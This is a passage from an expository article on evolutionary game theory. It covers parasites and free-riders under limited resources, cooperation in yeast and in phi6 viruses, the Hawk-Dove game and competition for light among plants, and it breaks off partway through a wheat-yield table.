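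With γ = 0.45, fighters died out unless players staked more than about 40% of their wealth. Above that level, fighters and cooperators could coexist while defectors disappeared. At b = 1.5, for example, cooperators coexisted with defectors at low stakes and with fighters at high stakes. Cooperators and fighters could coexist up to b ≈ 1.8, well beyond the point where defectors normally start to displace cooperators.

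At b = 1.1, the fighters' share peaked at just over 40% when players staked about 80% of their wealth, and it declined at higher stakes because losses became too severe. When b was high enough for cooperators to disappear, nobody replenished the wealth that fighters and defectors competed over, so it shrank.

γ matters because cooperators are usually richer than fighters. When γ is below 1, a larger stake improves the odds less than proportionally, so the poorer player gains on average. If a fighter stakes 1 against a cooperator's 4 with γ = 0.45, it wins about 35% of the time and gains about 0.75 on average. At γ = 1, it would win 20% of the time and break even on average. Fighters disappeared in the simulations once γ rose above about 0.6, so a small average gain was not enough for them to survive.

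A fighter's gain therefore depends on how rich its neighbours are and how wealth accumulates, whereas a parasite's is fixed. de Miguel-Arribas and colleagues found that if wealth never decayed, fighters took over for most values of ρ above 0.25 and cooperators died out. If players lost all their wealth after every round, fighters would have nothing to stake and could not survive.

The grid may also matter, because it lets cooperators interact mainly with each other. From watching the simulations develop, De Miguel-Arribas and colleagues attribute the survival of fighters to the mixture of cooperators and fighters in each neighbourhood. They did not simulate a well-mixed population, so it is unclear whether contests over accumulated wealth could sustain cooperators and fighters without the grid.

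## Parasites whose victims can run short

A parasite cannot steal food from a gull that has caught none. In the payoff matrix for free-riders and parasites, however, a parasite takes b_p from every partner. Requejo and Camacho modelled organisms that collect resources and split in two, and allowed victims to run out of resources. They found that free-riders and parasites can then coexist in a well-mixed population without mutation, memory or any way of recognising parasites.

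### How the model works

Each individual holds a stock of resources and inherits one of the two behaviours from its parent. Four things happen repeatedly to individuals picked at random:

1. The environment gives an individual a portion of resources. Both types receive the same amount on average.
2. Two individuals meet. A parasite spends E_c and takes E_r from its partner, or everything the partner has if that is less. A parasite that holds less than E_c does nothing.
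3. An individual whose stock exceeds a threshold E_s splits into two copies, each with half the stock.
4. Individuals die with probability f per meeting, however much they hold.

E_r corresponds to b_p and E_c to c_p, with E_r > E_c > 0. If every victim always held at least E_r, the game would be the usual prisoner's dilemma and parasites would take over.

As parasites spread, they rob each free-rider more often and leave it with less. The average take, E_r', therefore falls below E_r, while an attack still costs E_c. Suppose E_r = 500, E_c = 200 and four free-riders hold 800, 500, 200 and 100. Robbing each of them once yields 500, 500, 200 and 100, an average of 325, so an attack gains 125 on average after its cost. If parasites return before the victims have recovered, only the first has anything left, 300. The average take is then 75, and an attack loses 125 on average.

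### Where theft breaks even

Let p be the share of parasites that can afford an attack. The average payoffs are:

| | meets a free-rider | meets a parasite |
|---|---|---|
| **Free-rider earns** | 0 | −pE_r' |
| **Parasite earns** | p(E_r' − E_c) | −pE_c |

Parasites earn p(E_r' − E_c) more than free-riders, whoever their partner is. The game is a prisoner's dilemma while E_r' is above E_c. If E_r' falls below E_c, it becomes a harmony game and free-riders increase. If the two are equal, neither type has an advantage.

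Requejo and Camacho derive this balance by counting resources. In a steady state, each type must gain as much as it loses through theft, spending and death, which requires

p(E_r' − E_c) = f × (average parasite's stock − average free-rider's stock).

The right-hand side reflects the resources individuals still hold when they die. If deaths are rare compared with meetings, it is close to zero, which leaves E_r' = E_c.

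Extra parasites impoverish free-riders, which slows the free-riders' reproduction but also reduces what parasites can take. The balance is stable if the loss to parasites is the larger of these effects. To show how this can happen, Requejo and Camacho assume that the average take is proportional to the free-riders' share x, so that E_r' = ax for some constant a. The replicator equation becomes

dx/dt = p x(1 − x)(E_c − ax).

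Suppose a = 375 and E_c = 200. When free-riders make up 80% of the population, a theft yields 300 and parasites spread. At 30%, a theft yields only 112.5, less than the 200 it requires, and parasites decline. In both cases the free-rider share x moves towards E_c/a, or about 53%.

Requejo and Camacho believed this to be the first example of coexistence in a well-mixed population whose game is not a snowdrift game. The payoffs in the table are never those of a snowdrift game. However, once the take is proportional to x, the equation has the same form as one for a snowdrift game with fixed payoffs, where T − R = a − E_c and S − P = E_c. When the two types coexist here, they earn the same against each kind of partner, whereas in the snowdrift mixture they earn the same only when averaged over all partners.

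The result also depends on parasites spending effort before they know what they will get. Requejo and Camacho give the example of birds travelling to steal sticks from other birds' nests. A gull that could see its neighbours' catch, and chased only those whose catch was worth more than the effort of the chase, would never lose by stealing. Parasites would then take over again, however poor the free-riders became.

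### A rough formula and the simulations

The constant a has to come from how much free-riders hold. Requejo and Camacho suppose that when parasites are rare, free-riders' stocks are spread evenly between 0 and E_s. With E_s = 1000 and E_r = 500, half the victims hold at least 500 and lose exactly that. The other half hold 250 on average and lose everything. The average take is 375. In general it is E_r − E_r²/(2E_s), and setting the take equal to the cost gives the free-riders' share:

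x = E_c / (E_r − E_r²/(2E_s)).

With E_c = 200, this is 200/375, or about 0.53.

The formula assumes that deaths are rare, that stocks are evenly spread and that the parasites' take falls linearly to zero as free-riders disappear. The linear fall is doubtful because the environment keeps feeding free-riders however few remain, so parasites always have something to steal from them. Assuming a linear fall also means that the formula never gives free-riders a share of zero if theft involves any loss to the parasite. In the simulations, however, parasites took over completely when that loss was small enough.

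The table compares the formula with three simulations, all with E_s = 1000.

| E_c | E_r | Death rate f | Formula's share of free-riders | Simulated result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 700 | 0.01 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| 660 | 970 | 1 | 1.32 | The two types coexist |
| 660 | 670 | 1 | 1.48 | Free-riders take over |

In the top row, the population reached 54% free-riders from four different starting mixtures. The straight line predicts a take of 246 at that share, but theft breaks even only at about 300. Free-riders must therefore have held more than the formula assumes. Requejo and Camacho got better predictions by fitting a curve to the simulated takes.

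A share above 1 is impossible, and would normally mean that free-riders take over. If stocks were evenly spread, the average take could never exceed 500, so a theft that uses up 660 could never bring a net gain. The prediction that free-riders take over is right for the last row but wrong for the middle one, which is the coexistence run that Requejo and Camacho plot. Both runs average one death per meeting, while the formula assumes that deaths are rare. With so many deaths, what individuals hold when they die matters, and E_r' no longer has to equal E_c. Individuals also seldom live long enough to be robbed repeatedly. A single portion averaged roughly 800 units in these runs, so one portion could nearly refill an empty victim.

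Theft is still harmful when parasites coexist with their victims. In the run with rare deaths, the environment supplied 420,000 units per round to 9,960 individuals, or about 42 each. Individuals split if they hold more than 1,000 units, so deaths at a rate of 0.01 removed at most 10 units per individual per round. Parasites must have used up the rest by stealing, which is at least three-quarters of the supply. If there were only free-riders, only deaths would offset the supply, and the population would exceed 42,000.

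Cutting the supply to a fifth reduced the population to a fifth but hardly changed the mixture. The mixture also persisted in populations of about 93, though chance could eliminate one type. For example, in one run with a fluctuating supply, the population stayed at about 15 long enough for the free-riders to die out.

### Scarcity, survival and networks

*Analytical models for well-mixed populations of cooperators and defectors under limiting resources* (Requejo and Camacho, 2012) lets each individual hold at most one unit, so that the model can be studied with equations instead of simulations. A parasite can attack only if it holds a unit. It takes its victim's unit, if there is one, and loses its own with probability q. Here q measures the parasite's expected loss from an attack, not assortment.

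Free-riders survive in this version only if parasites attack often enough during their lives. In the equations, the threshold is about 17 attacks per lifetime when q = 0.5 and about 3.5 when q = 0.7. More attacks help the free-riders because parasites also rob each other, and a parasite with no unit can't attack until it gets another.

These models treat the resource as necessary for reproduction only. Requejo and Camacho had earlier studied a resource that individuals also need to stay alive, in *Evolution of cooperation mediated by limiting resources* (2011). In those simulations, one type displaced the other. The version with one unit or none behaves almost the same way. Parasites win when q is below 0.62, free-riders win when it is above 0.72, and the two coexist in the narrow band between. Requejo and Camacho think this band probably comes from allowing only two levels of resources.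 Costly theft can therefore protect free-riders in either case, but lasting coexistence over a wide range of costs seems to require a resource that individuals can live without.

In all these models, a smaller supply means fewer individuals, each with as much as before. *Scarcity may promote cooperation in populations of simple agents* (Requejo and Camacho, 2013) instead keeps the population size constant, as might happen where space limits it. A smaller supply then leaves less for each individual, and the mixture changes. Free-riders survive when the ratio of the parasites' attack rate to the rate at which each individual receives resources exceeds about 1/q³. For q = 0.5, this gives a threshold of 8, close to the exact value of 7.58. At a ratio of 4, only parasites remain, but cutting the supply to a third raises the ratio to 12, and free-riders can persist.

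Requejo and Camacho suggest that scarcity protects free-riders because fewer parasites have the unit they need in order to attack. Having less to steal would not explain the protection in this model, because the average take during coexistence depends only on q, not on the supply. Requejo and Camacho propose testing the prediction with microbes in a chemostat, a vessel in which experimenters can control the nutrient supply and keep the population roughly constant.

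In *Evolution of cooperation on scale-free networks under limited resources* (2014), two other physicists, Veradi Isfahani and Fazileh, first reproduced coexistence in a well-mixed population. They then simulated a network in which a few individuals have many neighbours and each newborn is linked to its parent. Free-riders survived at lower costs of theft than in the well-mixed population, but the range of costs that allowed coexistence was narrower. They suggest that free-riders cluster around well-connected individuals, which would be a form of assortment, but they did not check the network for clusters.

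Later models apply a similar feedback to a shared resource. *Punishment and inspection for governing the commons in a feedback-evolving game* (Chen and Szolnoki, 2018) models a renewable resource that shrinks or recovers depending on how many players restrain themselves and how much everyone consumes. It finds that well-adjusted punishment of overuse is not enough to protect the resource, and that cooperators must also take account of how fast it can regrow.

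### The claim about competitive exclusion

The ecologist Garrett Hardin summed up the competitive exclusion principle as "complete competitors cannot coexist". If two species live in the same place on the same resources, even a slight difference in reproduction rates will eventually eliminate one of them. Requejo-Martínez presents the coexistence of free-riders and parasites as an exception, the first he knows of. He does not count the coexistence he obtained through mutation, because in that case the types belong to one species. He also accepts Hardin's view that no experiment could refute the principle, since one of the species might still die out later, so a counterexample would have to come from theory.

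The model produces lasting coexistence, but free-riders and parasites are not complete competitors. Both receive resources from the environment, but parasites also live on the free-riders' stocks. Those stocks originally came from the same supply, but this is no more reason to expect one group to exclude the other than it is for rabbits and foxes, whose energy comes from the same grass. A shortage of well-stocked free-riders limits parasites much as a shortage of rabbits limits foxes.

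Requejo-Martínez also translates the principle into game theory by stating that two types cannot coexist in a prisoner's dilemma, a harmony game or a stag hunt. This statement omits the snowdrift game, in which two types coexist even with fixed payoffs. If any two types that share a supply count as complete competitors, snowdrift players were already an exception to the principle. If snowdrift players don't count because each type has the advantage when it is rare, free-riders and parasites don't count either, for the same reason.

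The model is better evidence that payoffs measured while every victim is well stocked can mislead. A biologist who measured them then would find a prisoner's dilemma and predict that free-riders would disappear, but the prediction could fail because the spread of parasites changes the payoffs.

### Whether a limit on giving could protect altruists

Altruists can run short too, but this does not help them in the same way. An altruist that can help only a fraction p of the time loses p c_a on average instead of c_a, so free-riders spread more slowly, but they keep an advantage as long as anyone helps. A limit on how much help a partner can use would reduce b_a, but b_a does not affect the gap between altruists and free-riders in a well-mixed population. A thief's gain, by contrast, depends on what its partner has, so stealing can leave it with a net loss when partners are poor.

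A parasite's net gain, b_p − c_p, corresponds to the altruist's cost, c_a, in the altruists' game. As the average take falls, the parasite's net gain shrinks to zero and then becomes a loss. A comparable limit on giving would therefore require the cost of helping to fall as free-riders spread, until helping benefits the helper. Requejo and Camacho see a parallel in biofilms, layers of bacteria that build a shared structure, where other researchers have proposed that changes in resource supply reduce the cost of cooperating. But nothing in the altruists' game itself lowers the cost of helping when free-riders are common.

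A cost that changes with the population does arise if helpers share in what they make. In Salahshour (2023), in *Evolution as a result of resource flow in ecosystems*, individuals collect energy, split above a threshold and die when they run out. Everyone at the same site plays a public goods game, in which helpers' contributions grow by a factor r before being shared. If λ is the energy supplied to each site and η is what each individual uses, both per time step, helpers can survive in a well-mixed population when

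r > (λ/η)/(1 − e^(−λ/η)).

The ratio λ/η is the average number of individuals that a site can support without help. For helping to evolve, r must exceed about 1.9 when this ratio is 1.5, and about 5 when it is 5. Helping therefore evolves more easily in poor environments, where fewer individuals share each site and a helper gets back more of what it contributes.

The threshold is where a helper's expected share of its own contribution covers its cost, so these helpers are weak altruists. As they spread, they produce more energy and the population grows. The sites become more crowded, and each helper's share shrinks until it just covers the cost. Helpers and free-riders can then coexist, much as free-riders and parasites do when theft breaks even. An altruist in the two-player game gets back none of what it gives, so crowding could not change its cost in this way.

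## Yeast and viruses that use what others make

Baker's yeast grows well on sucrose only after the enzyme invertase has split it into glucose and fructose. Invertase works just outside the cell membrane, so most of the sugar it releases drifts away to other cells. Some wild strains make no invertase, as MacLean, Fuentes-Hernandez and colleagues (2010) explain in *A Mixture of "Cheats" and "Co-Operators" Can Enable Maximal Group Benefit*. These strains consume the glucose and fructose without using resources to make the enzyme. Rankin and colleagues class invertase as a social good that exists because individuals contribute. Producers therefore look like altruists and non-producers like free-riders, which would make this a prisoner's dilemma.

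### Yeast that keep one per cent

In 2009, Jeff Gore, Hyun Youk and Alexander van Oudenaarden tested this by growing a producing strain and a non-producing strain together in sucrose. They estimated that a producer captures only about 1% of the sugar it releases. To increase the disadvantage of being a producer, they used producers that couldn't make the amino acid histidine and supplied less of it. They also varied the amount of glucose, which both strains can use without invertase.

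Non-producers spread when rare, as in a prisoner's dilemma, but over a wide range of conditions producers did too. Cultures that started with different shares of producers moved towards the same mixture, as in a snowdrift game. Less histidine or more glucose reduced the producers' share.

The explanation is that producers keep 1% of the sugar and that sugar has diminishing returns. Let ε be the share a producer keeps, c the payoff it loses by producing, and x the share of producers in the population. If each producer releases one unit of sugar, a producer gets ε + (1 − ε)x and a non-producer gets (1 − ε)x. If growth were proportional to sugar, the payoffs would be additive, and producers would be weak altruists if ε exceeded c and in a prisoner's dilemma with non-producers if c exceeded ε.

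But the first traces of sugar help yeast far more than later ones. Gore and colleagues modelled the benefit as the amount of sugar raised to a power of about 0.15. Since 0.01^0.15 is about 0.5, a lone producer that keeps 1% of its sugar gets about half the benefit of keeping it all. The table shows the payoffs for ε = 0.01 and an illustrative cost of c = 0.02.

| Benefit from sugar | T | R | S | P | Game |
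|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 0.99 | 0.98 | −0.01 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Diminishing | 0.998 | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0 | Snowdrift |

The additive matrix fails here because a producer's effect on itself depends on how many others produce. The sugar it keeps is worth 0.5 when nobody else produces, but only about 0.0015 when everybody does. With these numbers, the game is a snowdrift game for any cost between 0.0015 and 0.5. Above 0.5, even a lone producer has a net loss, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Doebeli and Hauert describe the same change in the original snowdrift story, when the cost of shovelling alone exceeds the benefit of getting home.

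In the yeast model, diminishing returns protect producers only if they keep some of their sugar and c isn't too high. If they kept none, both types would get the same amount, and producers would always do worse by c, however sharply the returns diminished. *Increased privatization of a public resource leads to spread of cooperation* reports that cooperators can become more common by keeping more of what they make. *The Non-Tragedy of the Non-Linear Commons* (2020) makes a stronger claim than the yeast model supports. It argues that benefits are never linear in biology, and that cooperation over non-linear public goods therefore needs neither assortment nor enforcement.

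Diminishing returns also mean that four payoffs are not enough to predict the share of producers. If payoffs changed linearly with that share, the snowdrift row of the table would give 96% producers. The curved benefit gives about 4%, because a few producers supply enough sugar for everyone to grow fairly well. Someone who measured each type only when it was rare would correctly predict coexistence but nearly reverse the proportions.

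MacLean and colleagues found that a mixture of producers and non-producers can grow better than producers alone, which is impossible in the game between altruists and free-riders. Diminishing returns are one way this can happen. If the cost in the yeast model were 0.3, producers alone would earn 0.70 each, while an even mixture would average about 0.75. The extra sugar from the second half of the producers would be worth less than the cost of making it.

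Wild-type yeast cells also adjust how much invertase they make. They make little when glucose is plentiful, so they produce mostly when their neighbours don't. Gore and colleagues noted that this is the best reply in a snowdrift game. It also means that "producer" is not the fixed behaviour it is in the matrix.

### A prisoner's dilemma inside a bacterium

Paul Turner and Lin Chao found the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma in phi6, a virus that infects bacteria. When several of these viruses infect the same bacterium, they share the proteins that each causes the cell to make, so a virus can reproduce using proteins encoded by others.

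Singhal, Balitactac and colleagues (2024), in *Experimental Evolution Studies in Φ6 Cystovirus*, describe how the cheat arose. For 250 generations, Turner and Chao grew three populations with five viruses for every bacterium, and three with one virus for every 500 bacteria. The crowded viruses evolved to do well when they shared cells, but did poorly when each had a cell to itself. The uncrowded viruses improved in both conditions.

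In 1999, Turner and Chao published a payoff matrix for one of the crowded viruses, φH2, and its ancestor. They set the ancestor's fitness among its own kind to R = 1 and mixed the two viruses in proportions from 10% to 90% φH2. When φH2 is very rare, it shares cells almost entirely with ancestors, so extending the trend in its relative fitness to 0% φH2 gave T = 1.99. Extending the trend to 100% gave P/S = 1.28, the fitness φH2 would still have relative to a rare ancestor.

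They still needed P or S on its own. They let the two viruses infect separate batches of bacteria and then mixed the infected cells, so no cell contained both types. φH2 did 0.83 times as well as the ancestor, which gave P = 0.83 and S = 0.83/1.28 = 0.65.

| | meets the ancestor | meets φH2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Ancestor earns** | R = 1 | S = 0.65 |
| **φH2 earns** | T = 1.99 | P = 0.83 |

These payoffs satisfy T > R > P > S. φH2 takes over, although a population of φH2 does worse than a population of ancestors.

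But the payoffs aren't additive. T − R is 0.99, while P − S is only 0.18, so cheating gains more than five times as much against ancestors as against other cheats. The effects don't multiply either, as one might expect because Turner and Chao measured fitness as a ratio. If they did, T/R would equal P/S, but the ratios are 1.99 and 1.28. *Cooperative Virus-Virus Interactions* illustrates viral cheating with the additive game, which gives the right winner for phi6 but doesn't show how the cheat's advantage shrinks as it spreads.

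The matrix also treats each infection as a meeting between two viruses. With an average of five viruses per cell, 88% of infected cells would contain three or more if the viruses landed on bacteria at random and all got in. T therefore describes one cheat among several ancestors, and S one ancestor among several cheats. Because these payoffs come from different kinds of cell, their average of 1.32, though higher than R, doesn't show that a mixed pair would produce more offspring than a pair of ancestors. *Collective action in an RNA virus* (2008) instead fits Turner and Chao's data to a model of collective action, which doesn't rely on pairwise meetings between cooperators and defectors.

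Turner and Chao later let the ancestor evolve under strictly clonal conditions, where a virus could not exploit unrelated ones. In *Escape from Prisoner's Dilemma in RNA phage Phi6* (2003), they competed the resulting cooperators against selfish viruses. This time the payoffs implied that the two would coexist. The selfish viruses still gained when rare, but they could no longer eliminate the cooperators.

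This is only a partial escape, since cheats remain in the population. It is also further evidence against additive payoffs, which can't produce a snowdrift game.

### Free-rider or parasite

The order of the payoffs does not show whether φH2 only makes less of the shared proteins or also takes more than its share, because both dilemmas can have the same payoff differences. Biologists describe it both ways. *Experimental Demonstration of the Prisoner's Dilemma* interprets φH2 as better at competing for the ancestor's products and worse at making its own. *Microbe Profile* describes the crowded viruses as having evolved to parasitize others.

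Without a partner, an additive free-rider would do better than an altruist, because it wouldn't bear the burden of helping. In *Reduced fecundity is the cost of cheating in RNA virus ϕ6*, Dennehy and Turner (2004) grew a representative cheat alone. The cheat produced fewer offspring per infected cell than its ancestor and took much longer to release them, so it isn't an additive free-rider.

This doesn't prove that the virus is a parasite. A virus that enters a cell alone soon shares it with its own copies, which also need the proteins it fails to make, so a poor producer would do badly. A parasite would also do badly if it kept using resources to exploit other viruses when there were none to exploit.

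It is more useful to compare how the victim does with and without the cheat. Adding a free-rider does not reduce an altruist's payoff, while adding a parasite reduces it by b_p. For phi6, the experiment would count how many offspring an ancestor leaves when it has a cell to itself and when it shares one with a single cheat. It also needs cells with two ancestors, because any second virus uses up some of the cell's resources. If the cheat only fails to contribute, the shared cell should produce fewer viruses in total, but about half of them should still be the ancestor's offspring. If the cheat is a parasite, the ancestor's share should be less than half.

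Experiments that mix viruses and bacteria in bulk can't easily provide this comparison, because they average over cells with different numbers of viruses. *Rage against the mean* notes that biologists have traditionally studied shared infections this way. It describes viral cheating as reducing the output of the other viruses in the cell, which is closer to parasitism than to free-riding.

Dennehy and Turner suspect that φH2 interferes with its competitors, perhaps by getting its own genome packed into the protein shells first, which would leave fewer shells for the ancestor. Singhal and colleagues report preliminary evidence that one of the virus's three genome segments, called M, is enough to make the virus unproductive when it infects a cell alone. Nobody has shown that M also gives the virus an advantage in shared cells, or that it affects packing. If M does both, φH2 is a parasite that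 also contributes less, and its game with the ancestor is closer to the one between parasites and altruists.

Defective interfering particles are a clearer case. These are viruses that have lost essential genes and cannot reproduce without an intact virus in the same cell. Some copy themselves faster than intact viruses because their genomes are shorter, and others carry extra sequences that packing enzymes favour. *Coevolutionary dynamics of viruses and their defective interfering particles* (Muthupandiyan and Yin, 2026) describes them as parasites that compete with intact viruses for the resources they need to grow.

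Yet defective particles are not in a prisoner's dilemma with intact viruses. They produce nothing when they have only each other, so P = 0, and an intact virus among them does better if it produces anything. Turner and Chao excluded defective particles because the two types should then coexist. A parasite that depends completely on its victims can therefore be in a snowdrift game with them.

The yeast that make no invertase are closer to free-riders. MacLean and colleagues note that both strains can also take up sucrose directly, so non-producers don't depend entirely on producers. Non-producers use up sugar that a producer might have caught, but another producer would too. If non-producers eat no more per cell than producers do, they differ only in not contributing. To find out whether they do any further harm, a biologist could compare how well a fixed number of producers grow alone, with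 added producers and with added non-producers, and measure how much sugar each strain takes up.

### Growth that does not come from the game

Growing each type alone also helps predict which one wins. Tarnita and Traulsen (2025), in *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory*, point out that the replicator equation assumes all types would grow equally fast without the game. Limiting histidine in the yeast experiment breaks this assumption, because it slows producers even when they grow alone.

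Tarnita and Traulsen replace the replicator equation with one that tracks the number of each type as well as its share. Each type has its own growth rate r when rare, and each individual it meets changes that rate by a fixed amount. In one example, these effects are T = 1, R = −3, P = −4 and S = −5, which is the order of a prisoner's dilemma. Most are negative because crowding slows growth. If both types have r = 1, defectors take over. If r is raised to 1.5 for cooperators only, their faster basic growth offsets what they lose in meetings, and the two types coexist, with cooperators making up about 18% of the population. A biologist who put only the effects of meetings into the replicator equation would wrongly predict that cooperators disappear.

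Population density can also change the payoffs. In *Population density constrains coexistence of cooperative and cheating Kluyveromyces lactis*, Zorrilla González and Travisano (2026) studied another yeast, whose cooperators form clusters that sink quickly. Cheats float unless they attach to a cluster, and the experiment selected for sinking. Over about 60 generations, cheats persisted better in dense cultures, where they often met clusters, and declined faster in sparse ones, even though the starting shares were the same. A payoff matrix measured at one density would therefore not predict the outcome at another.

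Even microbes that biologists don't think of as cooperators or cheats often have non-additive payoffs. In *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous*, Ascensao, Abedi and colleagues (2025) grew pairs of competing strains of the bacterium *E. coli* that carried one or two beneficial mutations. They started each competition with one strain at about 1%, 20%, 80% or 99% of the population. In about 80% of the pairs, a strain's advantage depended on how common it was, and usually shrank as the strain spread. In at least two pairs, the advantage became a disadvantage as the strain spread, so the two strains could coexist.

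Part of the cause is that food runs out. A strain that grows 10% faster than its competitor gains ground only while there is food. When it is in the majority, it finishes the food sooner, so its advantage over the whole cycle is about 9% smaller. Unequal values of T − R and P − S are therefore not enough to show that organisms share a public good. But this mechanism can't change which strain wins, so it doesn't explain the two pairs that could coexist. Nor does it explain φH2, which does worse than its ancestor when alone but better in shared cells.

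Ascensao and colleagues also found that they could not always use two strains' results against a third to predict how the two would compete with each other. They could if payoffs were additive, because strain A's advantage over strain C would equal A's advantage over B plus B's advantage over C. Measuring altruists and parasites separately against free-riders may therefore not show what happens when altruists and parasites meet.

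A "game assay" from cancer research could help with part of the problem. *A novel combination therapy for ER+ breast cancer suppresses drug resistance* uses it to measure how fast drug-sensitive and drug-resistant cells each grow in different mixtures. Fitting a straight line to each type's growth rates gives all four payoffs, not just the differences between them. But for yeast on sucrose, a straight line would miss the steep early benefit of sugar. The four payoffs also wouldn't show whether a cheat harms its partner or just fails to help it, unless some cultures were sparse enough for cells to grow almost alone.

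## Fights and plants competing for light

When two gulls land beside the same dead fish, they can share it, one can drive the other away, or they can fight. A gull ready to fight risks injury only if the other is too, whereas a parasite loses some fitness by stealing, whatever its victim does, so holding back from a fight is a prisoner's dilemma only under some conditions.

Animals of the same species seldom use their most dangerous weapons on each other. According to *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts* (Maynard Smith, 1974), the usual explanation was Julian Huxley's, that fighting with them would threaten the survival of the species. Maynard Smith and George Price had argued in 1973 that selection between individuals could explain this restraint. The Hawk–Dove game grew out of their work.

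### Hawks and Doves

A Hawk attacks and keeps fighting until it gets hurt or its opponent retreats. A Dove only displays, and retreats if its opponent attacks. Both belong to the same species. Suppose winning the resource adds V to an animal's payoff and an injury subtracts C.

Two Doves are equally likely to win, so R = V/2. A Hawk takes everything from a Dove, which escapes unhurt, so T = V and S = 0. When two Hawks fight, each has an even chance of gaining V or losing C, so P = (V − C)/2. *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (Maynard Smith and Parker, 1976) analyses this matrix.

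T is always greater than R, and R is greater than P if injuries cost anything. The type of game therefore depends on whether P is above S. *It is a prisoner's dilemma when V > C > 0 and a snowdrift game when C > V.*

With V = 4 and C = 2, the payoffs are T = 4, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0. Hawks take over, and the average payoff falls from 2 to 1. With C = 6, P falls to −1, so a Dove that retreats from a Hawk does better than a Hawk that fights one. Hawks settle at V/C, or two-thirds, of the population, and both types average a payoff of 2/3. Doebeli and Hauert point out that this mixture still has a lower average payoff than a population of cooperators would.

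The population does worst when C equals V, because Hawks still take over and their injuries cancel out everything they win. If C rises to 12, only a third of the population are Hawks and the average payoff recovers to 4/3.

### Paying always or only in fights

Suppose instead that a Hawk's loss comes from growing a heavy beak, and is the same whether or not it ever fights. A Hawk that meets a Dove takes the Dove's half-share, which is worth 2. The payoffs are those of the parasite matrix with b_p = 2, with 2 added to each. The table compares the two kinds of loss, matched so that two Hawks that meet lose the same amount on average under either.

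| Hawk's cost | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injury of 2, only in fights | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Beak costing 1, always | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Injury of 6, only in fights | 4 | 2 | −1 | 0 | Snowdrift |
| Beak costing 3, always | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 | Harmony |

Only T differs within each pair, but at the higher cost this difference changes the outcome. A gull that bears a cost of 3 for its beak does worse than a Dove would against either opponent, so Hawks disappear. If the cost arises only in fights, a Hawk still takes food from Doves at no cost, and Hawks remain in the majority.

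The kind of cost also affects how much assortment Doves need. In the Hawk–Dove game, T − R exceeds P − S by C/2, so the payoffs don't add even when the game is a prisoner's dilemma. With V = 4 and C = 2, the general formula that Marshall gives in *On the Suitability of the 2 x 2 Games* implies that Doves increase when

q > (1 + x)/(2 + x),

where q is assortment and x is the share of Doves. Rare Doves need q above 1/2, but they need q above 2/3 to take over completely. At q = 0.6, Hawks and Doves coexist in equal numbers. If the cost were a beak costing 1, there would be a single threshold of 1/2, and one type would always take over.

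### Retaliators, owners and long displays

Maynard Smith and Price also considered animals that change their behaviour during a contest. They concluded that when an injury reduces fitness more than the resource increases it, the stable behaviour is to display but fight back if attacked. Maynard Smith and Parker report a later correction by J. S. Gale and L. J. Eaves, who found that a mixture of Hawks and "Bullies", which attack but run away if their opponent fights back, can also be stable. Which outcome evolves depends on how the ancestors behaved.

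In the simple matrix, retaliators resist Hawks even when C is less than V, because a Hawk among them earns P while they earn R from each other. A retaliator doesn't need to meet the same opponent again, unlike the peaceful player that steals back from a thief. But without Hawks, Doves do as well as retaliators, so Doves could become common by chance and Hawks could then invade again.

Animals can also settle contests by a convention, such as fighting for what they hold and retreating from what another animal holds. If V = 4 and each animal is the owner half the time, two animals that follow this rule earn an average of 2 each. With C = 6, a Hawk among them averages 1.5, so the convention is stable. With C = 2, the Hawk averages 2.5 and spreads. The convention can therefore prevent fights in the snowdrift version of the game but not in the prisoner's dilemma.

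The winner of a fight may also incur a cost. *Dominance, Sharing, and Assessment in an Iterated Hawk–Dove Game* (2019) gives winners and losers separate costs. If both animals are equally likely to win, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when the two costs add up to less than V. If one animal is weaker, it may do better to retreat. For example, if V = 4 and only the loser bears a cost, C = 2, an animal that wins one fight in five loses 0.8 on average by fighting, while its stronger opponent gains 2.8.

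In a contest that consists only of display, both animals lose time until one gives up. Maynard Smith called the winner's prize v and looked for a stable waiting time. No fixed time is stable, because if everyone waited equally long, an animal that waited slightly longer would win every contest. If the time lost were worth more than v/2, everyone would lose on average and an animal that left at once would do better. The stable behaviour is to wait for a random time, with a constant chance of giving up at each moment.

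On average, two such animals together waste as much as the prize is worth, so neither gains anything. Economists who assume perfect competition among thieves predict the same complete waste. But the amount wasted on a display depends on when the first animal gives up, whereas the amount a thief wastes does not depend on its victim.

### Tall plants

Plants that compete for light by growing taller put growth into stems instead of seeds, though the total amount of light stays the same. Rankin and colleagues compare this to an audience in which the front rows stand up, until everyone is standing and nobody sees any better. If all the plants stayed short, they would share the same light and produce more seed, so Rankin and colleagues count their restraint as a social good.

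If growing a stem reduces a plant's payoff by the same amount, c_p, whatever its neighbours do, a tall plant is like a parasite. It takes light worth b_p from a short neighbour, but two tall plants each lose c_p. There would be no tragedy if c_p were zero, just as there is none when a parasite loses nothing by stealing.

The resources a real plant puts into its stem are only partly fixed. *Mixing varieties mitigates early root competition in wheat* explains that plants can detect neighbours from the colour of the light that leaves reflect, and respond by growing taller. A plant that does this puts more resources into its stem in a crowd than it would alone.

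*Uncovering the genetic basis of competitiveness and the potential for cooperation* (Biernaskie, Garzón-Martínez and colleagues, 2025) compared tall and dwarf lines of thale cress that differed in a single gene. Four dwarf plants in a pot produced 23.5 more fruits in total than four tall ones (95% confidence interval 7 to 40), so R exceeds P in crowded pots. When each plant had its own pot, dwarfs produced about 13 fewer fruits, though this difference could be due to chance. No pot contained both types, so the experiment doesn't show whether tall plants would displace dwarfs. The gene also changes the shape of the fruits and flower heads, so height may not explain the whole difference.

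Cossani and Sadras (2021), in *Symmetric response to competition in binary mixtures of cultivars*, grew four Australian wheat varieties at two sites, both separately and in alternating rows. Halberd, released in 1969, yielded 17% more beside Scepter, the newest variety, released in 2015, than among its own kind. Scepter yielded 13% less beside Halberd. Newer varieties were shorter, and yields in pure stands rose by 0.61% of Scepter's yield for each later year of release.

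The yields don't fit a prisoner's dilemma with Scepter as the cooperator, although this looks like one. If Scepter alone yields 100, Halberd alone would yield about 72, according to the trend. When the two grow side by side, Halberd yields about 84 and Scepter yields 87.

| | beside Scepter | beside Halberd |
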